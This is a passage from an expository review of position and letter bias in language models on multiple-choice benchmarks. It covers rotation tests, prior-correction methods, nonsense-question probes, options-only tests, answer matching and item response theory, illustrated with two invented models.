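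More capable models of the time, PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5, changed their answers more often when the options changed position than when the letters changed, in 17 of 18 comparisons. This seems to contradict what Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-3.5, but the two groups used different versions of the model and measured different things. RStd detects a preference only if it goes in the same direction over many items, while the rate of changed answers also counts changes that cancel out. Reordering the options could well have changed GPT-3.5's answers often but in no particular direction, while most of its consistent preference came from the letters.

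### Best and worst orders

In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2024) measured how much a score could change if someone who knew the answers chose the order of the options. They tested GPT-4, InstructGPT and a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on five sets of questions. On abstract algebra, Llama 2 scored 32% in the original order, 0% in the worst orders and 85% in the best. GPT-4's scores varied much less. On logic puzzles, it scored 92.3% in the original order, 84.2% in the worst orders and 97.3% in the best.

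Such a range shows how many items a model is unsure of, but it does not show which letter the model prefers. If an evaluator tried all 24 orders of every four-option item, Model C's score would range from 40% to 100%, because each unknown item has some orders with the correct text at C and some without. Model U's score would also range from 40% to almost exactly 100%, since 24 random guesses nearly always include a right one.

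Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjectured that the order of the options affects a model's choice when the model is uncertain among its top two or three. Consistent with this, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst orders grew with the error rate. When asked whether more than one option was highly probable, the models answered yes for over 94% of the items whose answers had changed. That figure would be more informative with the rate for the other items. They also found that placing the top two options first and last strengthened the effect of order, while placing them next to each other weakened it.

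### How large the preferences are in newer models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the answer-moving test on newer systems. The table shows the difference in percentage points between each model's scores at its best and worst answer positions on MMLU in English. "Reasoning" means the prompt asked the model to think step by step before answering.

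| Model | Direct answer | Direct, five examples | Reasoning | Reasoning, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Larger models generally had smaller gaps, but the 235-billion-parameter Qwen had a gap of 6.6 points on direct answers, larger than that of the 8-billion one. Worked examples in the prompt can widen the gap, and they nearly quadrupled it for the smallest Qwen, possibly because the correct answers in the examples were not evenly spread over the letters. Reasoning before answering reduced the gap for most models, though GPT-5.2 had its largest English gap when the prompt combined examples and reasoning. In 2023, reasoning had less effect, lowering gpt-3.5-turbo's RStd on MMLU only from 5.5 to 4.5.

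A model with a small gap in English can have a large one in another language. With the reasoning prompt, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points in Chinese, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3's was 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic. Each language had 1,425 questions, too many for chance to explain gaps that large. DeepSeek-V4's gap was at most 3.4 points in all five languages.

Li and colleagues call models that reason at length before answering nearly immune to position bias, but they tested only two such models on multiple-choice questions, both from DeepSeek. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), however, tested reasoning models on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and found that changing the option order or the place of the correct answer changed scores by more than five points in most cases. The set has 198 questions, so five points is about ten answers, and some of the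 change may be ordinary variation between runs. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) gave economic choices to four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters and estimated the strength of each model's position bias. Reasoning increased the bias in three models (for Llama 3.1, from 0.17 to 2.63) and reversed its direction in the fourth, from 0.31 to −1.14. The models' choices also became more deterministic in general, which could account for part of the increase.

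These findings are all consistent with a model falling back on a preferred position or letter when it can't work out the answer. Reasoning lets the model answer more items correctly, so it uses the fallback less often. When a question is still too hard, or has no correct answer, the preference can persist or even grow.

Some studies check for position bias by shuffling the options once and comparing accuracy before and after. *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark for models that read images, reports a change of a third of a percent. That is good evidence that option order doesn't explain the differences between its models' scores, but it can't rule out a fixed habit. Model C, for example, scores 55% on a balanced key before a random shuffle and about 55% after it. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* has a better design because it also tests whether the model chose all letters equally often.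 That test would reveal Model C's habit, provided the key is balanced.

Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, took 899 questions from Chilean teachers' examinations and put the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn. They swapped it with the option already in the target position and left the other two alone. Some models avoided D, but the researchers note that they could not tell from this design whether these models avoided the letter or the last position. A model's ordinary score was very close to its average over the four placements, as expected when the correct answers are spread roughly evenly across the positions.

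Different models favor different letters. *SCOPE* (2025) found that, among slightly older systems, ChatGPT models, Llama models and Gemini 1.5 Flash most often chose the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to choose the last.

### Lists of up to one hundred options

Long lists can reveal position preferences that are hard to see with four options. In their Korean spelling test, Lee and Son placed each of 30 misspelled sentences in 1,000 randomly drawn lists at each length. They measured the preference for early positions as the share of a model's picks in the first ten positions minus the share of correct answers there. With 100 options and the harder distractors, the difference was 53 percentage points for HyperCLOVAX-Think and 31 for EXAONE 4.0, whose accuracy fell from 81% with four options to 14% with 100. The difference was under three points for Gemini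 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro.

The measure of early preference was also under two points for the Korean model A.X-4.0, but that model picked from the last 20 sentences more than twice as often as from the first 20. Because the measure misses late preferences, plotting the whole distribution is safer. The models answered with the number of the sentence, so these results can't separate a preference for early positions from a preference for low numbers.

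A list of 100 sentences also makes a long prompt, and the length alone might have confused the models. Lee and Son tested this by adding irrelevant text to prompts of every list length. Most models changed little, but HyperCLOVAX-Think was the exception. On the easier distractors, a passage of English prose lowered its accuracy with 100 options from 80.0% to 64.9% and raised its excess of early picks from 9 to 18 points. Irrelevant text can therefore change how strongly a model prefers early options.

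### Rotating every item

The most thorough test is to present each question with its options in every possible order, but this soon becomes impractical as the number of options grows. Four options have 24 orders, five have 120 and ten have more than 3.6 million. Even with four options, testing all 24 orders of MMLU's 14,042 questions would take 337,008 model calls.

Cyclic rotation needs only as many runs as there are options, or 56,168 calls for MMLU. The evaluator starts with the original order and moves the last option to the front for each new run, until every text has appeared once at every letter. The table shows the procedure for an invented item with options p, q, r and s, where p is correct. Each cell shows the letter chosen and, in brackets, the text at that letter.

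| Order shown (A, B, C, D) | A model that knows p | A model that wrongly believes q | Model C | Model U, one possible run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, q, r, s | A (p) | B (q) | C (r) | B (q) |
| s, p, q, r | B (p) | C (q) | C (q) | D (r) |
| r, s, p, q | C (p) | D (q) | C (p) | A (r) |
| q, r, s, p | D (p) | A (q) | C (s) | D (p) |

A mistaken belief produces answers as consistent as knowledge does, because the model chooses q whichever letter it appears under. Model C ignores the text of the options and is right in exactly one of the four orders on every item.

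An evaluator can apply a stricter rule and count an item as correct only if the model gets it right in all four orders. Model C passes only the 160 items it knows. Model U passes the items it knows plus about one more by luck, because the probability of guessing correctly four times in a row is (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256. Strict scoring therefore gives both models about 40%, the share of items they know.

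The recorded letters distinguish Model C from Model U. On an item it can't solve, Model C gives the same letter all four times. Model U does this on one such item in 64, on average, because 4 of the 256 possible sequences of letters repeat a single letter.

| Over four rotations of the 400 items | Model U | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 55% | 55% |
| Items right in all four orders | about 161 | 160 |
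| Items on which the chosen text changes | about 236 | 240 |
| Of these, items with the same letter all four times | about 4 | 240 |

The last two rows don't require the answer key, so this check also works on questions whose answers nobody has verified. It requires the stored letters, because scores of 1 or 0 alone for each order don't distinguish a Model C item from one on which Model U guessed right once.

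Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, turned this distinction into an exact formula. They define the flip rate as the share of items on which the chosen text changes across the rotations. An item that doesn't flip spreads its answers evenly over the letters, as the first two models in the example do, so only flipping items can make the overall letter counts uneven. It follows that

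spread of all letter shares = flip rate × spread of letter shares among flipping items

where "spread" is the standard deviation across letters. They call the last factor the positional skew. Model C has a flip rate of 0.60 and a skew of 0.43, the largest possible with four options, and the product is 0.26. Model U's flip rate is almost the same, at 0.59, but its skew is close to zero. A score that reports only how often answers change would rate the two models as equals.

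Real models differ on both factors. Across 41 models and 12 benchmarks, the flip rate fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. Within a single benchmark, flips occurred mainly on items where the model gave its top two options similar probabilities. A large Qwen model on one benchmark and a small Llama model on another had nearly the same overall spread, but with opposite combinations of the two factors. High accuracy also limits what rotation can reveal. Every item that flips produces at least one wrong answer, so a model that averages 95% on a four-option test can flip on at most 20% of the items.

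In the example, q follows p in every order except where the list wraps round, so rotation can't detect the influence of neighbouring options that Pezeshkpour and Hruschka observed. Testing all 24 orders could therefore raise the flip rate found with four rotations, but not lower it.

### Estimating the preference and dividing it out

Averaging each text's probability over the rotations cancels a preference for a letter, but every item then costs four runs. Zheng and colleagues proposed a cheaper correction called PriDe. It treats the probability a model gives a letter as the product of two parts:

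P<sub>observed</sub>(letter *i*) = P<sub>prior</sub>(letter *i*) × P<sub>content</sub>(text at *i*) / *Z*

The prior is the model's preference for a letter regardless of the text beside it. It also includes any preference for a position, because each letter keeps the same position in an ordinary prompt. The content part is the model's assessment of the text, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

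Rotating the options lets an evaluator calculate the model's prior over letters without the answer key. For each letter, the evaluator averages the logarithm of its observed probability across the four orders. Each letter is paired with each option's text exactly once, so the text contributes the same amount to every letter's average, and any differences between the averages come from the prior. Exponentiating the averages and scaling them to add up to 1 gives the prior.

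Suppose a model's prior is 0.4 for C and 0.2 for each other letter, and its content probabilities are 0.45 for p, 0.25 for q, 0.25 for r and 0.05 for s. In the original order, the products of prior and content probability are 0.09, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.01. The model answers C, which is r, although the content probability of p is nearly twice as high. Dividing each observed probability by the prior for its letter ranks p first again.

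PriDe uses the rotations for only a small sample, typically 5% of the items. It averages the priors from those items and divides the average out of the model's answer probabilities for all the rest. This takes an average of 1.15 runs per item instead of four, or about 16,150 calls for MMLU. If a service returns only text, the probabilities have to be estimated by repeated sampling. For gpt-3.5-turbo, Zheng and colleagues sampled 100 answers for each set of probabilities.

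The saving depends on the prior measured on a few items also holding for the others. The evidence that it does is fairly good. Estimates from 2% and from 20% of the items were similar, and priors from one subject area reduced the bias in others. Accuracy fell slightly when the areas were far apart, so Zheng and colleagues recommend a new estimate when the subject changes. Ok and colleagues confirmed that the estimate captures something specific to each model. Dividing out a model's own prior reduced its positional skew, while dividing out the same numbers assigned to the wrong letters increased it.

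However, the correction barely changed the flip rate. Asking each question in one order and its reverse, then multiplying the two probabilities for each option's text, removed about a third of the flips. Some of those flips disappeared because a model chose the same wrong text every time. A correction can therefore make a model more consistent without making it more accurate, so an evaluator who wants to find a fallback should measure it before applying a correction.

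### A constant preference or a fallback

Model C's preference appears only on items it can't solve. The prior in PriDe applies to every item, but it changes the answer only when the leading options would otherwise have similar probabilities.

An evaluator can look for the difference by plotting letter choice against item difficulty. Difficulty should be estimated from other models' results, because the tested model's own errors are affected by its letter habit. Suppose Model C can answer 75% of the easiest third of the items without guessing, 35% of the middle third and 10% of the hardest. Across the rotations, it would choose the letter C 44%, 74% and 93% of the time, respectively. Model U's line would stay at 25% throughout.

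A rising line shows that the preference affects answers more on hard items. A constant prior also produces a rising line, so the line doesn't prove that the preference is absent on easy items. Items of middling difficulty are more informative. In the PriDe example, the model would answer C in the first three orders and D in the fourth, where C holds s, the text it finds least plausible. A pure fallback never produces this mixture, because on each item the model either follows the same text through all four orders, giving four different letters, or answers C four times.

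Many mixed items in the middle of the scale therefore point to a constant preference. However, a model that can rule out s but knows nothing else, and answers C unless s is in that position, gives the same three Cs. The letters alone therefore can't distinguish a constant preference from partial knowledge combined with a fallback.

The published evidence doesn't settle the matter for real models. Zheng and colleagues found that PriDe mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence, and that the new answer was usually one of the model's two leading options. A constant preference would affect close decisions in this way. Wei and colleagues found that the larger models changed their answers more often in the harder subjects of MMLU, which both accounts predict. Statistical models that estimate both kinds of preference at once can use more of the data than a plot.

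### Adding an "I don't know" option

Adding an option can also change a guessed answer. In *Second Guess*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) asked four small models each question twice, the second time with "I don't know" inserted at a random place among the four options. If the answer changed, they treated the model as uncertain and discarded its answer. This cut wrong answers from 40% to 20% of all questions and raised accuracy on the remaining questions from 60% to 68%. It also discarded some correct answers, so the share of questions that ended in either an error or a discarded correct answer fell less, from 40% to 29%.

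As on *CARTE*, the models hardly ever chose the new option, "I don't know", but adding it still changed their answers where they were guessing. Of the answers that Qwen3-4B had got wrong on one difficult test, 2 moved to "I don't know" and 21 moved to another option, right or wrong.

A model that guesses by a fixed habit can pass this test. Suppose Model C still answers C when "I don't know" is added as a fifth option. If the new option goes first or second, the text at C changes. If it goes third, Model C appears to admit ignorance. If it goes fourth or fifth, the text at C stays the same. Averaged over the five positions, 96 of Model C's 240 guesses would keep their original text and look like confident answers, compared with 48 for Model U if it guesses evenly among the five options. If "I don't know" always goes last, where a test designer might naturally put it, all 240 of Model C's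 guesses would look confident.

The evaluator can run the test twice, once with the new option first and once with it last. A model that knows the answer will choose the same text both times. The text Model C chooses changes in the first run and stays the same in the second. The evaluator has to record the letters and compare the texts too, because comparing only the letters would make Model C look perfectly stable in both runs.

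### Consistency in Humanity's First Exam

Strict scoring over rotations is one example of a wider practice of testing whether a model succeeds every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 prompts that most people would find easy, grouped them into families of four close variants, and tested 18 models. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family. The leading models almost always had at least one success in four. Across all 18 models, the gap between that rate and the rate of consistent success ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

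Independent failures could produce a gap of this kind without any fixed habit. If a model succeeds on each attempt 97% of the time and its failures are independent, it will succeed four times in a row 88.5% of the time, which is close to the observed average. Kelly and colleagues also kept only starting prompts that at least one of five calibration models had failed, so the exam concentrates on known weaknesses.

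A preference for certain answer letters probably doesn't explain these failures. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and the published examples ask for free replies, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. A multiple-choice version could put the correct count at a different letter in each variant. Model C would then fail any family it didn't know, as Model U usually would, and only its choice of the same letter in all four variants would reveal its habit.

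## Scores obtained when the question is missing or meaningless

If the question is missing or consists of random words, the model cannot answer from knowledge, so any pattern in its answers comes from a habit or from a cue in the format, such as the solved examples in the prompt. Rotating the options leaves the question in place, so the evaluator still has to work out which answers came from knowledge.

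On 1,000 meaningless four-option items with a balanced key, Model U and Model C would both score about 25%. Model C would answer C every time, while Model U would choose each letter about 250 times, usually within about 14. The letter counts therefore measure the fallback distribution directly, because no known answers dilute Model C's preference as they did on the 400-item test. Accuracy well above 25% on meaningless items would mean the model had found unintended clues to the answer key.

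### Questions made of random words

Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, built such a test, NonsenseQA. It has 1,000 questions of five to twenty random words, each with four options of one to six random words. The researchers chose the "correct" option at random and kept the answer key balanced. Nothing connects a question to its answer, so a model should score 25%.

The experiment covered 13 models with downloadable weights, and each prompt began with five solved nonsense questions. In each run, the correct answer had the same letter in all five examples and in every test question. A model that repeated the examples' letter would therefore score 100%. The table shows accuracy in percent for seven of the models, first with ordinary letters and then with a revised format in which a dash replaces each letter and the model must answer with the option's text.

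| Model | Letters, mean | Letters, lowest and highest run | Dashes and full text, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.4 | 92.4 to 97.3 | 54.0 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 95.2 | 92.9 to 99.4 | 49.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 89.1 | 83.8 to 96.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.7 | 43.3 to 84.1 | 33.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 56.6 | 34.4 to 84.7 | 29.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.4 | 33.4 to 62.4 | 26.8 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 40.3 | 30.1 to 49.5 | 30.4 |

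Always giving the same letter cannot explain these means. A model that always answered C would score 100% in the run with the answers at C and 0% in the other three, for an average of 25%. Any other habit that stayed the same across the runs would also average 25%, so the high scores must come from the examples. The wide range for a model like Gemma 3 12B shows that it copied some letters or positions more readily than others, and a fixed preference could contribute to that.

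Nowak and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning. gpt-oss-20b's reasoning referred explicitly to the answers to the earlier questions. Qwen3-8B's reasoning didn't mention them, but the model still scored far above chance. Gemma 3 27B used them only occasionally.

*ABCD* states in its lay summary that several models scored above 95% and that most of these fell to roughly 25% under the new format, but its detailed table shows only two models with means above 95%, and those fell to 54% and 49%. *ABCD* also reports that every model scored about 25% when the correct answers were in random order, but the table lists scores of 34% to 99% under "original" order. That column probably holds one of the runs with the answer at a fixed letter, because the averages in the table fit four runs per model, while the design calls for five.

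### What the dashes changed

The revised format replaces the letter before each option with a dash, so the model has no letters to prefer or copy. It also asks the model to write out the text of its choice, and a small language model then matches the reply to the option closest in meaning. Asking for the text reduced copying more than removing the letters did, and making both changes reduced it most. Mean accuracy on NonsenseQA across all 13 models fell from 67% to 35%.

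Nowak and colleagues then moved the correct answers around on five real benchmarks. When dashes replaced the letters in front of the answer options, the variance of a model's accuracy across the runs fell to about a third. It fell most on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. With letters, Nemotron 3 Nano scored 63.9% on this test in the original order and up to 94.4% when the correct answers were in the same position as in the examples. With dashes, all its scores were between 72.7% and 75.2%.

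Part of that improvement comes from undoing an effect the test itself introduced, since ordinary benchmarks don't put every correct answer at one letter. On GPQA, where the researchers didn't change the examples, the variance fell by about half. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, it hardly changed. The format also lowered some models' scores. Phi-4, for example, dropped from 83.1% to 78.0% on CommonsenseQA in the original order.

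Labeling the options with dashes instead of letters stops a model from favoring a particular letter, but it can still favor a position, for example by copying out the third option every time. To look for a fallback answer, an evaluator could run NonsenseQA with no examples, or with examples whose answers are spread evenly across positions, and report how often the model picks each position. Running it once with letters and once with dashes would show whether the model favors a letter or a position.

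### Real options without a question

When only the question is removed, the option texts can still give the answer away. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested four models on just the options from MMLU, ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues). In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark pairs, the model scored higher than it would have by always giving the letter that was most often correct. Llama 2 scored 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 points above that baseline.

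In *Does Question Really Matter?*, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 17 models on six benchmarks. On MMLU, almost every model kept more than half of its ordinary score. On HellaSwag, InternLM-2.5-7B scored 74.9% without the passages and 89.2% with them. Newer systems can also beat chance without the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) found that all 12 of their models did so, and that GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC.

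A fixed fallback would score 25% on a balanced answer key with or without the question, so these results are not evidence of one. Cao and colleagues confirmed that the order of the options mattered little: when they shuffled them, the average score on ARC changed only from 38.37% to 38.19%. The models must have been using the content of the options, and the dispute is about what information they drew from it.

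Cao and colleagues mainly blame contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data. They trained Llama 2 7B on 15 MMLU subjects, and its options-only accuracy rose from 30.8% to 63.1% on those subjects and from 27.7% to 36.5% on 15 others. Contamination can therefore produce such scores, but the experiment doesn't establish that it did so in the published models. In 2024, Balepur and colleagues found no sign of memorization when they blanked out the options or replaced all four with the correct one. The two findings are compatible, because both changes removed the original set of options and so could not have revealed whether a model had memorized it.

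Models can also use cues in the wording of the options. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small Qwen model to pick correct options without the questions, then tested it on other items. It scored 39% on MMLU, 41% on the ten-option MMLU-Pro and 83% on a two-option version of TruthfulQA. When prompted without this training, the same model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro, so a benchmark can contain cues that a model doesn't fully use.

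Some of the models' methods are closer to what the test is meant to measure. Balepur and colleagues (2025) sorted 180 pieces of written reasoning and found models recalling facts, ruling out false statements and guessing the missing question. On ARC, the guessed question matched the real one in 83% of the cases where the model answered correctly and 9% of those where it answered incorrectly. Models also used shallow tricks. On an item about heat-producing reactions, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because the other options belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose a glass bottle.

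The table shows what each source of answers would produce alone on four-option items with a balanced key. In the first and third columns, the prompt has either no examples or examples with evenly spread answers.

| Source of the answer | Nonsense items | Nonsense items, answers placed as in the examples | Real options, no question | Question put back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant letter | 25%, all one letter | 100% at that letter, 0% at the others | 25%, all one letter | Still 25%, all one letter |
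| Letter copied from examples | About 25% | Near 100% at every letter | About 25% | Little change |
| Cue in the option text | About 25%, no favored letter | About 25% | Above 25%, same text in any order | Little change |
| Partial knowledge | About 25%, no favored letter | About 25% | Above 25% if the options suggest the question | Accuracy rises |

To test more directly whether a model follows a text cue or uses partial knowledge, an evaluator can put an unrelated question above the options. A model that follows a text cue will keep its choice, while one that uses knowledge should often change it. In 2024, Balepur and colleagues compared unrelated questions with questions the models had inferred from the options. Accuracy was higher with the inferred questions in 11 of 12 cases, which suggests that the models used them.

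### Options without any content

Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*, removed the content of the options too. Their prompt asked for the best of four options, all worded "choice", and they averaged each letter's probability over all 24 orders of the letters. This gives a prior like the one PriDe estimates from rotations, but without using any questions. All five models they tested, all with at most about 11 billion parameters, favored A wherever it appeared.

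They then compared these probabilities with accuracy on real MMLU questions, grouped by the letter of the correct answer. The two were almost perfectly correlated for GPT-2, Mistral and Solar, although each correlation was calculated from only four points, one per letter. For Llama 2 and Llama 3, the correlation was not significant.

Moore and colleagues also proposed Nvr-X-MMLU, a variant made up of four versions of MMLU. In each version, a different letter is never the correct answer. The final score is the lowest of the four accuracies. A model that always answers A scores zero on the version where A is never correct and about 33% on the others, so its final score is zero. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of four real models and the scores the two invented models would get on their own test.

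| Model | Never at A | Never at B | Never at C | Never at D | Ordinary key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.7 | 33.6 | 33.3 | 32.4 | 23.1 |
| Mistral | 27.3 | 44.5 | 46.8 | 51.2 | 39.3 |
| Solar | 50.3 | 62.5 | 60.8 | 59.4 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3 | 56.0 | 58.6 | 57.1 | 62.9 | 57.4 |
| Model C | 60 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 55 |
| Model U | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |

The one low score identifies Model C's letter, and GPT-2 shows the same pattern in an extreme form. But the minimum is unfair to Model C as a measure of knowledge. Both invented models can answer 40% of the items without guessing, yet Model C's minimum is 40% and Model U's is 55% because its lucky guesses count. Reporting all four accuracies avoids this problem.

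### Replacing an option with "none of the above"

*WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) keeps the question but replaces a randomly chosen option with "None of the above", which it places last. On a four-option item, this removes the correct option a quarter of the time, making "None of the above" the right answer. *WiCkeD* leaves an item unchanged if a second option could pass as correct once the best one is gone, which is the case for about 20% of MMLU.

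Across 18 models, accuracy fell by 12 points on average. Qwen2.5-7B lost 19.7 points, while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lost 7.3. Reasoning before answering made little difference to the average loss on the MMLU benchmarks, where GPT-4o still lost 3.9 points.

A fall of this size doesn't show that a model defaults to a fixed letter. If the original key is balanced, the new one is too, because the deletions move some correct answers up the list and "None of the above" is correct on a quarter of the items. Always answering C still scores 25%. Suppose that when the correct option is removed from an item they could originally answer, Models U and C use their fallback strategies rather than identifying "None of the above" as correct. This affects 40 of the 160 items each could answer. Model C gets all 40 wrong, because the correct answer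 is now always D, and its total falls from 55% to 45%. Model U guesses about ten of them correctly, and its total falls to 47.5%.

The answer letters would again distinguish the two models. Model C would answer C on all 100 items without their original answer. These items have real questions and plausible wrong options, so they are more like ordinary test material than random words are.

### Is the habit on nonsense the habit on hard questions?

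The main objection to all these tests is that a model may treat nonsense differently from a real question it can't answer. Cao and colleagues excluded chat models because such models may refuse an input that has no question. A model given random words may also search the prompt for any pattern, as gpt-oss-20b did with the examples. On a hard chemistry question, it can do other things, such as rule out two of the options.

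The base-rate results are mixed. For three of the models, the preference for A on empty options predicted accuracy on real questions, so the preference carried over to some extent. The Llama models had the same preference on empty options, but little of it showed up in their MMLU scores. Moore and colleagues also averaged over all the questions a model answered, easy and hard, so they did not isolate the ones where it had to fall back on a fixed preference.

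An evaluator can test whether nonsense items reveal a model's fallback, meaning the letter it tends to pick when it doesn't know the answer, by using one model and one prompt format, with no examples. The evaluator first counts the letters the model picks on nonsense items. The evaluator then finds real questions that the model gets wrong when it answers freely, and shows each one with its options in all four rotations so that an attractive wrong option cannot favor any letter. If the model leans toward A on nonsense and toward D on these real questions, the nonsense test has not measured its fallback.

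The two preferences need not be equally strong, because a model that cannot produce an answer may still recognize it in a list. If Model C recognized the answer to half of the selected questions and chose C on the rest, it would pick C on 62.5% of the rotated items, compared with 100% on nonsense. Its share of Cs should approach 100% as the questions get harder.

Prompts between the two extremes would help to explain any difference. In 2024 Balepur and colleagues used real questions with blank options and with four identical options. They reported accuracy, but counts of how often each letter was chosen would be more useful here. Even a close match would not separate the constant preference from the fallback, because answers to nonsense reflect both. Fei and colleagues estimate the two separately, using answers from 189 models to 31,554 items.

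### Replacing multiple choice or repairing it

Chandak and colleagues prefer to remove the answer options. In their method, answer matching, the model sees only the question and writes an answer, and a second model checks whether it means the same as the reference answer. A model therefore can't score points by always choosing the same letter. On a set of hard mathematics problems, they measured how well several grading methods agreed with a rule-based check of the written answers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Answer matching with a 1.7-billion-parameter model as the grader scored 0.97, and multiple choice scored 0.26. The large model DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.98 as a grader when it had the reference answer and 0.72 when it had to judge correctness without one. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA, answer matching agreed with human graders about as well as the graders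 agreed with each other.

The change lowered accuracy on GPQA Diamond by over 20 points and altered the rank of several models. Running the benchmarks cost no more than before, because models wrote longer replies when they were given options.

Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, share much of this criticism but would keep multiple choice for some purposes. They estimate that only about 7% of requests in one collection of ChatGPT conversations ask the model to evaluate or compare things, so they want more tests with written answers. For real tasks that involve choosing from a list, such as judging two replies, they propose repairs from educational testing. They would have question writers follow published rules for good distractors, subtract points for wrong answers, and let models abstain. They also suggest asking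 the model to justify its choice, which would expose a model that picked C and happened to be right.

Many existing questions, such as "Which of the following is smallest?", can't be answered without their options. When Chandak and colleagues kept only questions with a single answer that a model could give without seeing the options, they lost more than half of the items, and the rest were skewed toward science and mathematics. They did not test whether a model could get credit from the matcher by giving vague or multiple answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) adds that comparing answers with a reference can miss correct ones that are less specific than the reference.

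Removing the answer options doesn't always change how models rank. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared 850 pairs of answers from six chatbots, with and without options. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on the grader, but the order of the chatbots was identical. That result covers only one day's news questions, and six systems offer fewer chances for a change of rank than the larger group that Chandak and colleagues tested. Multiple choice may often be good enough for ranking chatbots, but the gap of about 16 points matters to anyone who wants to know how often a chatbot is right.

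When a model answers freely, the grader can also reintroduce a fallback. In *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), the tested model answers without seeing the options, and a second model must then pick the closest one, even if the answer is incomplete. If the answer fits none of the options, the second model's tendency to favor a certain letter can decide the score. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) found similar rules in scoring programs for image benchmarks. When a reply doesn't clearly name an option, some programs take the nearest one however poor the match, some choose at random, and one assigns a default class. An evaluator who finds too many Cs should check how many the grader supplied.

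Free answers give a better estimate of what a model knows than multiple-choice answers do, but they can't show which option the model would favor in a list, because there are no option letters to count. Chandak and colleagues themselves suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside answer-matching scores, because a model that does well only on answer matching may have learned to produce wrong answers that the matcher accepts.

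## Guessing in item response theory

Rotating the options and replacing the questions with random words both require new runs of the language model, but evaluators often have only a published table of which models got which items right. Psychometricians analyze such tables with item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that predict each answer from the respondent's ability and the item's properties. In 1968 Birnbaum introduced an IRT model with a guessing parameter. That parameter can't distinguish Model C from Model U. If the correct answers are placed at random, no other analysis of one run's right-or-wrong scores can distinguish them either.

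### Ability, difficulty and the item curve

IRT starts from a response matrix, which has a row for each respondent (here a language model) and a column for each item. Each cell holds 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. The simplest version gives every respondent one number, its ability θ, and every item one number, its difficulty *b*. The probability of a right answer is then

P = σ(θ − *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>)

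This is the one-parameter logistic model, or 1PL. A respondent whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and one unit less lowers it to 27%. Plotting P against θ gives the item curve, an S shape that rises from 0 to 1. Each larger version of the model adds one parameter per item.

| Version | Probability of a right answer | The added number |
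|---|---|---|
| 2PL | σ(*a*(θ − *b*)) | Discrimination *a*: how steeply the curve rises |
| 3PL | *c* + (1 − *c*) σ(*a*(θ − *b*)) | Floor *c*: the chance of success at very low ability |
| 4PL | *c* + (*d* − *c*) σ(*a*(θ − *b*)) | Ceiling *d*: the chance of success at very high ability |

Psychometricians usually call *c* the guessing parameter. The ceiling allows for careless slips by able respondents.

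Take an item with a difficulty of 1, a discrimination of 1.5 (the 1PL fixes this at 1), a floor of 0.25 and a ceiling of 0.95. The chances of success at three abilities are:

| Ability | 1PL | 2PL | 3PL | 4PL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 12% | 5% | 29% | 28% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 62.5% | 60% |
| 3 | 88% | 95% | 96% | 92% |

Adding the guessing floor to the 2PL raises the weakest respondent's chance of a correct answer by 24 percentage points and the strongest respondent's by only 1, because a respondent who usually knows the answer rarely has to guess.

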